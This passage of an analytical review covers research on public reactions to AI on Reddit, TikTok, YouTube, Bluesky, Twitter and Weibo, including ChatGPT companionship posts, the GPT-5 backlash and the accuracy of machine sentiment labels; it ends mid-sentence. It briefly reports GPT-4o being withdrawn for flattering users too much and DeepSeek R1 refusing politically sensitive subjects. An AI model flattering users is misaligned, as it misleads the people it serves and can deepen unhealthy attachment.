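Many subjects became less common, but posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it or treating it as a companion rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both kinds of post grew much faster after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

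To test when a subject's trend changed, Dai and colleagues fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

λ(t) is the subject's expected share of posts on day t, β₀ is the starting share, and τⱼ is the date of release j. The term max(0, t − τⱼ) is zero before the release and then counts the days since it. γⱼ is therefore the change in slope at that release. Suppose a subject stays at 1% of posts until GPT-4o and then gains 0.004 points a day. After 500 days it has gained 2 points and makes up 3% of posts.

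The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and accepted a bend in a trend only if it appeared in at least half of them. The trends for posts about therapy and attachment both had bends at GPT-4o's release that passed this test. The trends for posts claiming that AI was conscious and posts containing long, poetic passages by ChatGPT bent upwards on 30 July 2024, when OpenAI released a more natural voice mode.

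These dates don't prove that GPT-4o caused the growth, and Dai and colleagues don't claim so. ChatGPT's memory feature, released only weeks earlier in April 2024, may well have made the chatbot easier to get attached to. Also, because the line could bend only at the date of a listed release, a bend at GPT-4o's date could reflect a change that happened slightly earlier or later. Still, so many related subjects started growing within a few months that something about ChatGPT, or how people used it, had probably changed.

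About 20% of therapy posts included a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts, so the growth in posts about emotional use didn't necessarily darken the mood. Across all posts, the share of these stories that were about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards. People who wrote about companionship were less content. Of their posts, 6.6% included a complaint that ChatGPT had recently got worse, compared with 1.0% of therapy posts. A change in ChatGPT's personality probably matters more to someone who thinks of it as a friend.

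Dai and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have spotted this growth at the time. They built a monitoring system that tests new posts every day and limits the overall risk of a false alarm. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. However, the researchers chose to monitor therapy after they knew it had grown. An earlier version of the therapy topic, based on posts up to March 2023, never triggered an alert.

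### How new models changed the mood

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared sentiment before and after 35 model releases. For each one, they took all the posts about that company in a fixed number of days on either side of the release. The number was 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and 25 for DeepSeek, based on how often each company released models. They then subtracted one share from the other:

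change = (negative posts after / all posts after) − (negative posts before / all posts before)

If 380 of 1,000 posts (38%) were negative before a release and 720 of 1,500 (48%) afterwards, the change is +10 percentage points. The researchers calculated the change in positive posts the same way. The table shows the changes for six releases, in percentage points.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Positive | Negative |
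|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |

Sentiment shifted significantly around 17 of the 35 releases, far more than the two or so expected by chance. GPT-4o wasn't one of them. Across OpenAI's releases after ChatGPT, positive posts rose by an average of 0.9 points and negative posts fell by 0.5, but neither change was significant. Negative posts about OpenAI rose by almost 19 points over three years, so most of that rise must have happened outside these launch periods. For example, negative posts became steadily more common in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Users may have grown tired of a model's faults, or noticed changes that OpenAI made without a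 major release.

To explain the shifts, the researchers compared how common their themes were before and after each release, and read 20 random posts from each of the themes that had changed most. What they found by reading posts is more convincing than the percentages because, to save computing time, they checked each post only against the themes that a language model had proposed for its batch, about 13 of the 236. Two coding themes that grew after Claude 4 were recorded in 0% of posts before it, either because nobody had discussed them or because the model hadn't proposed them for the earlier batches.

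The posts about GPT-4o were mostly about waiting for features. OpenAI had demonstrated spoken conversation and the ability to react to what a phone's camera showed, but most of these features weren't available at launch. Posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any theme. Overall sentiment hardly changed, perhaps because many of these users wanted the product but couldn't get it.

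Access failures were an even bigger problem for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The number of posts grew 19-fold as new users arrived, and many of them got error messages. Others admired the engineering and the low price, or complained that the model refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects. The 16-point rise in negative posts is a rough estimate, because each of the 119 earlier posts accounts for almost a percentage point. It also compares a small group of early followers with many newcomers, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their opinion of DeepSeek.

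Claude 4 launched alongside the general release of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. In samples of 100 posts, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 before the release to 64 afterwards. The samples exaggerate the rise because the first came from shrinking themes and the second from growing ones. Even so, many users clearly liked the tool, though they still complained about prices and usage limits.

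Anthropic's next model, Claude 4.1, had a worse reception, and the share of negative posts rose by 6.4 points. A bug reduced the quality of its answers in late August 2025, and Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits at around the same time. The share of negative posts then fell by 7.7 points after Claude 4.5. The same 2,695 posts appear to serve as both the "after" period for Claude 4.1 and the "before" period for Claude 4.5, since the two periods are adjacent and have the same count. At least part of the improvement after Claude 4.5 was therefore a recovery from an unusually bad period.

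Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe the reaction to Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as divided because positive and negative posts both increased. Only the negative increase was statistically significant, so the evidence for a backlash is stronger than the evidence for a divided reaction. Some users complained about outages and limits. Others argued about whether Musk's "truth-seeking" chatbot was censored, so some of these posts may reflect opinions of Musk as much as of the model.

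### The backlash against GPT-5

In April 2025, many users complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much. But on 7 August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model, with little warning, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes how users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built up with the old one. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October it promised a version with a personality closer to GPT-4o's.

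In the 46 days after GPT-5's release, posts claiming that performance had declined rose by 9.3 points, posts about disappointed expectations by 8.8, and complaints about removed features by 6.8. Some users had lost what felt like a companion, while others said that GPT-5 was worse at writing or coding, or had disrupted the way they worked.

Dai and colleagues estimated how much of the anger involved emotional ties. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts in r/ChatGPT, or 27% of the total, complained about a version of the product, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Of these, 164 were also about therapy or companionship. A finer sorting of the complaints found another 242 that expressed grief, described a relationship-like bond or criticized limits on the model's emotional behaviour. Together, these 406 posts made up 30.5% of the complaining posts.

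Dai and colleagues call this a minimum, since they didn't find emotional subgroups among the general expressions of frustration and may have missed some. But the figure also depends on broad categories, which can include someone mourning a lost conversation because it contained months of work. Counting only the posts labelled as therapy or companionship gives 12%. Even that is high compared with the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that concern companionship or social and emotional issues, according to OpenAI researchers cited by Dai and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because people don't post about everything they use ChatGPT for, but it suggests that a small share of use can produce a large share of the public reaction.

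Most of the complaints, however, weren't clearly emotional, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that theories of attachment support reading the campaign to save GPT-4o as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found both grief and practical objections in about 1,500 posts from X. Some users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others wrote as if someone had taken away a trusted colleague. Many were angry that OpenAI hadn't given them a choice.

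*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar complaints in English, including those of one user who compared the change to "losing a companion" and another who said the new model struggled with reasoning. The same person can feel grief and have practical objections, so it may be a mistake to ask which one drove the backlash.

Larger collections of posts from the Keep4o campaign can't show how common either reaction was among ChatGPT users, because people who were indifferent to GPT-4o or preferred GPT-5 had little reason to join. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 of the campaign's posts by theme. Posts about experiences with GPT-4o and trust in OpenAI's response together made up 30%, and posts about the campaign itself made up 11%.

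Attachment was strongest in communities devoted to AI relationships, where the tone changed gradually. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with romantic AI companions. Their interrupted time series showed a small immediate change after GPT-5's release. The wording had been getting more positive by 0.00017 a day before the release, but afterwards it became more negative by 0.00033 a day. Over 100 days, that decline adds up to only 0.03 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

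The way the researchers collected the posts may explain some of this reversal. Between October and December 2025, they downloaded the forum's highest-scoring posts and its newest posts, up to Reddit's limit of 1,000 each. The newest posts were probably all written after GPT-5 came out. Many of the older ones were included because they were popular, though the researchers also added other posts by the same users. Happy stories may be more popular than everyday complaints. In a separate survey by Lee and colleagues, some people with AI companions welcomed GPT-5, and one described a companion as "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

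After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 percentage points. This drop can't be directly compared with the 10.3-point rise in August, because the two figures are measured from different starting periods. The themes of the posts suggest that people had mostly calmed down, though one user still insisted that "the soul of 4o" was gone. Complaints about removed features fell by 9.2 points and those about limits and censorship by 10.6, while narrower complaints about technical problems and content moderation increased.

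The campaign continued into early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would also stop offering GPT-4o to software developers. The data from Rahimzadeh and colleagues end in December 2025, so they can't show whether the announcement caused a second wave of negative posts or most users had moved on.

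## Do other platforms and countries show a different balance?

On TikTok and YouTube, videos that embrace AI outnumber videos that reject it by about 3 to 1, while Reddit posts about AI companies were more often negative than positive. Part of this gap probably comes from how researchers chose and counted the posts. Research on users of Bluesky, which has a reputation for hostility to AI, covers how much they post and how a few of them reason, but not how many approve of AI. On the Chinese network Weibo, people's positions depended heavily on the subject and didn't clearly shift between January 2023 and August 2024.

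### AI videos on TikTok and YouTube

Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, an article in an online newsletter, covers roughly 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, with over 2 billion views in total. Free Systems searched for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos with speech-recognition software. Language models then sorted them in three passes:

1. They filtered the videos for relevance and for a position on AI.
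2. They checked those labels more strictly and gave each one a confidence score.
3. They assigned the videos to topics from a fixed list.

People checked samples by hand to help set the minimum confidence required for a label. Free Systems calls the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" because many videos coded as positive show someone using AI without arguing for it.

| Adopting AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
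|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Threats to human existence | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

The most common complaint, creative theft, is one that illustrators on Twitter also make. On TikTok, the people making this complaint seem organized. They use hashtags such as #noAI, run campaigns to commission work from human artists, and jointly ask for AI content to be taken down. Videos about jobs were often personal, and many named someone to blame. On TikTok, these videos often dealt with manual and service work rather than office jobs.

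The percentages are shares of views, not of videos. This suits the aim of finding out what people see as they scroll, but it means a few very popular videos can strongly affect the results. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes an AI-generated story about a heartbroken ginger cat that had 186.5 million views. One video of that size would make up about 9% of 2 billion views, which is more than threats to human existence account for among resisters' views. Small differences between topics, such as 8% versus 6%, therefore don't mean much.

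### Does making or watching an AI video mean approval?

A reader commenting on the article objected that counting AI memes as positive confuses the form of a video with an opinion about AI. Someone who posts a video of dancing pandas may love the software or may just want views. Li and Banks note that TikTok pays creators mainly for videos that go viral, which makes cheap AI clips attractive to people with no particular opinion of AI. Transcripts don't help much with videos like the panda one, which have no speech to transcribe.

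Leaving the memes out would shrink the lead considerably:

3 × (1 − 0.43) = 1.7

Adopters would then lead by 1.7 to 1. Without the videos that show off creative tools, the lead would be only about 1.3 to 1. These figures are rough because they apply shares of views to what Free Systems describes as a ratio of videos.

Another reader pointed out that watching a video doesn't mean endorsing it. A video with 2 million views counts the same whether viewers enjoyed it or mocked it in the comments. Recommendation systems also show people videos they never asked for, so the 3 to 1 ratio may partly reflect what creators have an incentive to produce. This is a good objection to treating views as votes, but it applies to resisters' videos too, since people also watch those in order to disagree. It therefore doesn't show that the true balance is more negative.

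The search words may matter even more. A video had to match a word associated with praise or criticism, which leaves out many neutral videos. The ratio of favourable to critical videos also depends on how many of each the word lists find. Suppose the two platforms had 900 favourable videos and 600 critical ones, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the positive words found two-thirds of the favourable videos (600) and the negative words found one-third of the critical ones (200), the ratio in the collection would be 3 to 1.

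Free Systems accepts that its ratio doesn't show that people feel positive about AI in general. It also treats the videos as a guide to what Americans see, although the method it describes selects videos by keyword and year, not by country. The topics on each side are more informative than the ratio. Adopters' videos about entertainment and help with everyday problems drew far more views than their videos about scientific progress, and resisters' videos about art drew more views than those about data centres.

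### What people object to in their feeds

Many viewers call this kind of content "AI slop", meaning low-effort, mass-produced material that fills their feeds. Li and Banks collected 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase between January 2023 and October 2025. These posts and comments came from six subreddits, including r/youtube, r/instagram and r/FacebookAIslop, and many were about videos on other platforms.

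| Theme | Posts and comments | Share of 516 | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | 59% | Merged bodies, cruelty to animals, plots that make no sense |
| Pushy algorithms | 110 | 21% | Repetitive feeds, controls that don't work |
| Resistance | 103 | 20% | Blaming creators and executives, boycotts, mass reporting |
| Entertainment | 80 | 16% | Enjoyment, nostalgia for the older internet |

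The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could fit several themes.

Bad drawing was the most common single complaint, with 108 posts, and 92 posts objected to what the videos showed. People asked why so many featured animal abuse, or why the villain was always a black cat. Another 39 posts complained about falsehoods. One person's parents had stopped a prescribed medical treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements.

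Only 35 posts rejected content simply because a machine had made it. Better software could therefore remove many complaints about distorted faces without satisfying people who object to violent stories or the lack of a human artist.

Other users blamed the platform more than the technology. Some had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, but the videos kept coming back. They probably add views to the videos they are trying to avoid, which somewhat supports the objection that views aren't endorsements.

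This collection can't show how common dislike of AI videos is, because "slop" is already an insult. More surprisingly, 68 of the 516 posts (13%) expressed enjoyment. Some people found the clips funny or cute, and one praised a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". One researcher did the initial coding and a second reviewed the themes, so the exact counts are less reliable than the range of complaints.

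### Is Bluesky hostile to AI?

Bluesky is a network similar to Twitter that grew after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. In early 2026, its developers released Attie, an AI tool that helps people design their own feeds. Attie's account soon became the second most blocked on the network. News coverage said this was because Bluesky's users were against AI.

Blocking is clearer evidence of disapproval than a negative word in a post. But people may block Attie because they dislike all AI, because they object to Bluesky spending money on it, or because they don't want to see this one account. The ranking also doesn't include the share of users who blocked Attie.

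For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 20 people who use Bluesky or Mastodon, a similar network made up of independently run servers. They asked about seven uses of AI, including correcting the grammar of a post, making an image to go with it, and summarizing a feed. Participants considered the technology itself, how a platform introduced it and what it was for. Hardly anyone was simply for or against AI, and the same person could accept one use and reject another. Interviews with 20 volunteers can't show how many users hold each view, but they suggest that someone who blocked Attie might still accept a spelling checker.

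A larger study of Bluesky, *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026), measured activity instead of attitudes. It identified groups through starter packs, which are user-made lists of recommended accounts, and counted who mentioned DeepSeek in January and February 2025, around the release of its R1 model. The table shows five of the 17 groups.

| Group | Members | Posted about DeepSeek |
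|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 349 | 19.8% |
| Activists against AI | 588 | 16.0% |
| AI researchers | 1,826 | 10.7% |
| Artists who use AI | 277 | 4.3% |
| Artists opposed to AI | 2,398 | 1.2% |

The group labels come from the starter packs' names and descriptions, so they don't show what anyone thought of DeepSeek. The group sizes don't show how common each position is on Bluesky either, because they depend on which packs the researchers found, and those packs favour prominent accounts.

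Huynh and colleagues also estimated how far the discussion spread within each group, using a model borrowed from the study of epidemics:

R₀ = (β / γ) × λ

β is how readily a discussion passes from one account to its followers, γ is the rate at which people drop the subject, and λ measures how strongly the group's network of follows can amplify it. If R₀ is above 1, a discussion can grow by spreading through the group. Below 1, it fades unless outside news keeps it going.

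Around 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store and AI shares fell, activists for and against AI reacted almost equally strongly to the news itself. But R₀ peaked at 1.8 among supporters and 1.1 among opponents. About half the difference came from the supporters' network and half from how readily they took up the subject from each other. The estimates are based on only about 69 supporters and 94 opponents who posted, and they have no margins of error, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

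The activity counts are still useful for judging other studies. Activists against AI posted about DeepSeek almost as often as activists for AI, so a burst of posts after a release isn't a sign of approval. A search for "DeepSeek" would also find only about 29 of the 2,398 artists who explicitly oppose AI.

### The same launch on five platforms

Alipour, Galeazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Social Dynamics*, compared the reaction to ChatGPT on five platforms from 25 November 2022 to 25 February 2023. They searched each platform for "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" and sorted the English posts into the same set of topics.

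| Platform | Posts collected | Subject that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2,597,347 | Risks, such as bias and misuse |
| Facebook | 220,750 | Education |
| YouTube | 26,676 | Finance and investment |
| Reddit | 25,278 | Creative writing |
| Instagram | 19,119 | Image generation |

People discussed jobs on all five platforms. The differences between platforms seem to reflect what each one is for. People use Instagram to share pictures, and YouTube already had a large audience for videos about money. Combining the data from all five would hide these differences, because Twitter supplied about 90% of the posts.

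The researchers also compared the tone of the topics, using news articles linked in the posts rather than the posts themselves. They scored each article by subtracting its percentage of negative words from its percentage of positive ones, so someone who shared a gloomy article to ridicule it would count as negative. Linked articles averaged 1.6 in posts about image generation, −0.7 in posts about education, and −1.2 in posts about risks. Only 31,208 posts, about 1% of the collection, had a usable link. The scores aren't broken down by platform, so they can't show whether Facebook users liked ChatGPT more than Twitter users did.

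The platforms also reacted at different speeds. Alipour and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of people who had posted about ChatGPT:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(t − β)))

Here f(t) is the share of eventual participants who had joined by day t, α is the steepness of the curve, and β is the day on which half had joined. That was about day 52 on Reddit, day 54 on Twitter and YouTube, and day 64 or 65 on Facebook and Instagram. If the early enthusiasm on Twitter also faded on other platforms, a difference between Twitter and Facebook in the same week would partly reflect Twitter being at a later stage.

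Spam also affected the platforms unequally. The filter removed about 600,000 of the 800,000 Facebook posts. These were unrelated to ChatGPT but used #chatgpt alongside popular tags such as #viral and #cr7 (for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo).

### Comparing countries on Twitter

Countries are easier to compare when the posts come from one platform. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets in many languages from ChatGPT's first two months. They used a language model to label each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT and to infer the user's country from their profile. Across all 117 countries, 51% of tweets were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative, close to the results for tweets in English.

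The researchers then compared countries using scores for national culture developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One of them, individualism, runs roughly from 0 to 100. People in more individualist countries started tweeting about ChatGPT earlier but were more negative. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a negative rather than a neutral tweet by e^0.006. For two countries 50 points apart, that gives:

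e^(0.006 × 50) = 1.35

If the less individualist country had 20 negative tweets for every 50 neutral ones, the more individualist one would have about 27. Its odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet would be about 14% lower. Countries whose people are less comfortable with uncertainty also had fewer positive tweets, but not more negative ones.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that people in individualist countries may see ChatGPT as a threat to their autonomy, creativity or jobs. Timing probably doesn't explain the result, since people who joined early were generally more positive, which should have made these countries look more positive too. However, each country has only one score, and individualist countries also tend to be richer. Twitter users in Nigeria may also be less typical of their country than those in Britain. The result could therefore reflect individualism, wealth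 or differences in who uses Twitter.

They also conclude that the mood on Twitter cooled after the first days because newcomers were more critical, rather than because early users became disappointed. The comparison shows that people who joined the discussion later were less positive. It's weaker evidence that early users kept their opinions, because it uses each person's average stance and doesn't track how that stance changed.

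Language can also affect what a collection of posts contains. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) covers tweets in 14 languages and found that some topics appeared in many languages and others in only one. French users, for example, wrote about pensions, and Korean users wrote about Korean politics and the Korean alphabet. In Japan, people called the chatbot "ChatGPT-kun", adding a title normally used for boys or younger colleagues. A sentiment tool designed for English could easily miss the affection in this nickname.

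### What people discussed on Weibo

Weibo is a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* started with 595,403 Weibo posts that matched 18 search terms between January 2023 and the start of September 2024. The researchers kept the 152,485 that discussed how AI affects people or society. They left out advertising, tutorials, product news and entertainment with no clear social consequence.

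Work and productivity was by far the largest topic, at 37% of these posts, followed by the future of humans and AI (15%), creative work and originality (14%), misinformation and deepfakes (13%), regulation (12%) and education (11%).

The researchers labelled each post's stance, and it differed greatly between topics:

| Topic | Negative posts |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 83% |
| Fairness and ethics | 68% |
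| Privacy and data security | 64% |
| Long-term and existential risk | 62% |
| Credibility and transparency | 57% |

Posts about work, education and regulation were mostly neutral. The most favourable topic was the future of humans and AI, but only 34% of those posts were positive. The Weibo sample excluded most entertainment, which produced many of the "adopting" videos on TikTok, so these results don't show that opinion on Weibo was more pessimistic.

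Work's share of the discussion fell by 8.3 percentage points over the 20 months, while education's share rose by 6.6 and the share for emotional interaction with AI rose by 4.0. Stance hardly changed. The researchers estimate that the negative share rose by 0.3 points and the positive share by 1.5, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

These estimates hold the mix of topics and search terms constant, so what a Weibo user sees could still have changed. Suppose 83% of posts about misinformation are negative, compared with 20% of all other posts. If misinformation grows from 10% to 20% of the discussion, the overall negative share rises from 26% to 33%, even though neither group of posts has become more negative. Something like this may have happened in late August 2024, when posts about deepfakes surged.

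In an earlier study, *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) report that attitudes on Weibo tended to become more positive as AI improved. The study came out in June 2023, so it covers at most the first few months of the later study's period, and attitudes could have improved before levelling off. They also found 16 times as many monthly discussions of ChatGPT as of Ernie Bot, its main Chinese competitor, even though ChatGPT was hard to access from mainland China. Many of these users were probably reacting to news and screenshots more than to their own experience.

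Direct comparisons of China and the United States have focused on how people talk about AI. In *AI Privacy in Context*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that discussions of chatbots and privacy followed different patterns on Twitter and Weibo. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) describes Chinese discussion of chatbots and voice assistants as top-down, echoing the government's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American discussion as driven more by companies and their products. Favourable posts on Weibo could therefore reflect genuine optimism, repetition of official messages, or the removal of critical posts by censors, and researchers usually can't tell which from the text of a post.

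### Users, format, recommendation or method?

The ratio of favourable to unfavourable posts gives a rough comparison of platforms. It leaves out neutral posts, which the video study hardly collected.

| Collection | Favourable posts for each unfavourable one |
|---|---|
| TikTok and YouTube, 2026 | 3.0 |
| The same videos without memes | 1.7 |
| Tweets from 117 countries, November 2022 to February 2023 | 1.7 |
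| Reddit posts that name one AI company or model, 2022 to 2025 | 0.5 |

A single decision about how to treat memes can make the video results match the tweet results. The match is a coincidence, because the tweets are three years older, but it shows how much of the apparent difference between platforms could come from method. The Reddit figure is also hard to compare, because many of the mildly favourable posts classed as neutral there would count as adopting AI in the video study.

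Differences in method probably can't explain all the variation between platforms, because Alipour and colleagues used the same search terms and period on every platform and still found different subjects. Some of the variation must come from who uses each platform and some from its format. The two are hard to separate because people choose a platform partly for its format. Illustrators, for example, join Instagram because it displays pictures. Video also suits demonstrations of what AI can make, while Reddit forums suit questions or complaints that need an answer.

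The effect of recommendation is easier to test. Researchers could report the balance of the same videos twice, first counting each video equally and then weighting by views. If adopters' lead were much larger when weighted by views, audiences or algorithms would be favouring their videos. If the lead were about the same in both counts, it would come from what creators chose to post.

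## How accurate are the labels?

The labels in the main studies are accurate enough to show large differences, such as negative posts outnumbering positive ones by two to one. They are much less reliable for gaps of a few percentage points and for subjects that make up 1% or 2% of posts. Published accuracy scores can hide this, because researchers often calculate them on posts that are easier to label than the rest or that contain a different mix of opinions.

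### What the published scores measure

| Study | How the researchers chose the posts | Agreement between people | Machine compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 200 comments at random | Kappa 0.63 | F1 0.70 |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 150 posts, 50 from each category of an earlier machine labelling | Alpha 0.71 | F1 0.82 |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 2,690 posts, most of which two language models had linked to trust or distrust | Kappa 0.42 | F1 0.80 |
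| Baxter and colleagues | 871 non-neutral tweets on which two programs agreed | Disagreements settled by discussion | 84% accuracy |

Qi and colleagues drew their comments at random, so their score should hold for the whole collection, within sampling error. But an F1 of 0.70 doesn't show which mistakes GPT-3.5 made. It could get the same score whether it often mistook neutral comments for negative ones, which would overstate negative sentiment on Reddit, or negative comments for neutral ones, which would understate it.

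Rahimzadeh and colleagues' model tended to label posts positive or negative when people considered them neutral. It labelled 51 of the 150 posts negative, 34 positive and 65 neutral, while the majority of their three annotators labelled 42 negative, 26 positive and 82 neutral. The model correctly labelled 40 of the 42 negative posts, but about a third of the posts it labelled positive were not positive according to the annotators.

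The trust study had the most human labels and the lowest agreement. Five people labelled each post, and the researchers kept only posts on which at least three agreed. After this and other quality checks, 2,227 posts remained, and on 39% of those only three of the five people agreed. The machine's F1 of 0.80 was therefore measured without the posts that divided people most, although the full collection still contains such posts.

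Posts expressing neither trust nor distrust were also underrepresented, making up only 17% of the labelled posts but 41% of the full collection. GPT-5.1 was much worse at recognizing these posts (F1 0.60) than those expressing trust (0.84) or distrust (0.89). Based on how often it recognized each label, it would label about 75% of the full collection correctly, not 80%. As a result, both trust and distrust are probably overstated. The balance between them is more reliable, because the model confused one with the other only nine times in a test of 446 posts.

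GPT-5.1 found only 15% of the posts that express both trust and distrust, so such posts could be several times as common as the reported 1%.

The 84% accuracy reported by Baxter and colleagues needs the most caution. They combined GPT-3.5 with Syuzhet, a program based on a word list, and kept only the 871 of 1,806 tweets on which the two agreed. GPT-3.5 alone scored 72% on the full set, but it would also score 84% on those 871, so the 12-point improvement comes from dropping the harder half of the tweets. A program that called every tweet positive would score 83% on the 871 and 74% on the full set, where it would beat GPT-3.5. The researchers had labelled every tweet by hand, so their findings about health care don't depend on the programs.

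### What agreement between people shows

High agreement shows that labellers applied the same rule, but the rule may not be a good one. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, counted news of a rejected project as opposition. Two labellers could follow that rule perfectly and still record someone who only shared a headline as an opponent.

Findings are less reliable when annotators often disagree about the labels behind them. When Gaba and De Cristofaro compared teachers with students, their two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.24 on whether a post presented AI as potentially helpful. They argued that GPT-4 could replace a human annotator because it agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. This argument has some merit, but a kappa of 0.24 is easy to match. Their results on AI detectors are more reliable because the model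 and the annotators reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.81 on those labels.

A better model can't remove this kind of disagreement, because when people split three to two over a post, even an excellent reader will often disagree with the majority. In the trust study, GPT-5.2 scored 0.79, while a much smaller model from 2019, trained on the researchers' examples, scored 0.77.

### Correcting a measured share

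If we know how often a machine makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true share of posts with some feature. Call the true share p and the measured share q. The machine finds a proportion s of the true cases and correctly rejects a proportion t of the other posts. The posts it flags are the true cases it finds plus the others it wrongly includes:

q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives:

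q = p × (s + t − 1) + (1 − t)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) derives for medical screening tests. A sentiment classifier is a similar test, where negative posts take the place of patients with the disease.

Take the 38% of Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues labelled negative, and suppose, purely for illustration, that s = 0.80 and t = 0.90:

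p = (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40

The true share of negative posts would be 40%. In 1,000 posts, the machine would find 320 of the 400 negative ones and wrongly add 60 of the other 600, for a total of 380. It would make 140 mistakes, but the 80 posts it missed and the 60 it wrongly added would mostly cancel out in the total.

The researchers found different error rates in their own check. Their model correctly labeled 95% of the negative posts and wrongly labeled 10% of the others as negative. Correcting for these errors lowers the negative share from 38% to about 33%. The same calculation lowers the positive share from 20% to about 14%. Negative posts still outnumber positive ones, by a slightly wider margin.

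Even this correction is rough. The 90% comes from only 108 posts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, which would put the negative share between 27% and 36%. The sample may also have been unusually hard to label. The earlier labelling had mistaken at least 32 of its 82 neutral posts for positive or negative, so they were probably more ambiguous than most neutral posts. If so, the model is more accurate on the full collection, and the true negative share is closer to 38%.

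### Why rare subjects suffer most

The same formula has a much larger effect on the 1.2% of r/ChatGPT posts that the security researchers counted as being about privacy or security. Suppose that s = 0.80 again and that the machine correctly rejects 99% of unrelated posts. These rates are also illustrative:

p = (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79 ≈ 0.0025

The true share would be about 0.25%, roughly a fifth of the measured share. In 10,000 posts, about 25 would really be about privacy, and the machine would find 20 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,975, or about 100. Five out of six flagged posts would be mistakes, even though the machine would label about 99% of all posts correctly.

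Small changes in t then matter enormously:

| Unrelated posts correctly rejected (t) | Corrected share, if 1.2% was measured and s = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | Below zero |
| 99.0% | 0.25% |
| 99.5% | 0.88% |
| 99.9% | 1.38% |

A share can't be negative, so the first row means at least one of the assumed numbers is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to scientists' comments on papers, sets such results to zero. Zero would be just as misleading for a subject like privacy, because some people do post about it.

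A validation sample of the usual size is too small to distinguish these rows. If researchers checked 200 unrelated posts and found no mistakes, the true value of t could still be as low as 98.5%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless the machine's labels are almost perfect. It therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases.

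### Errors in comparisons

Comparing two periods or communities is safer than estimating a single share, provided the error rates are the same in both. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows why. The term for false positives, 1 − t, appears in both measured shares and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

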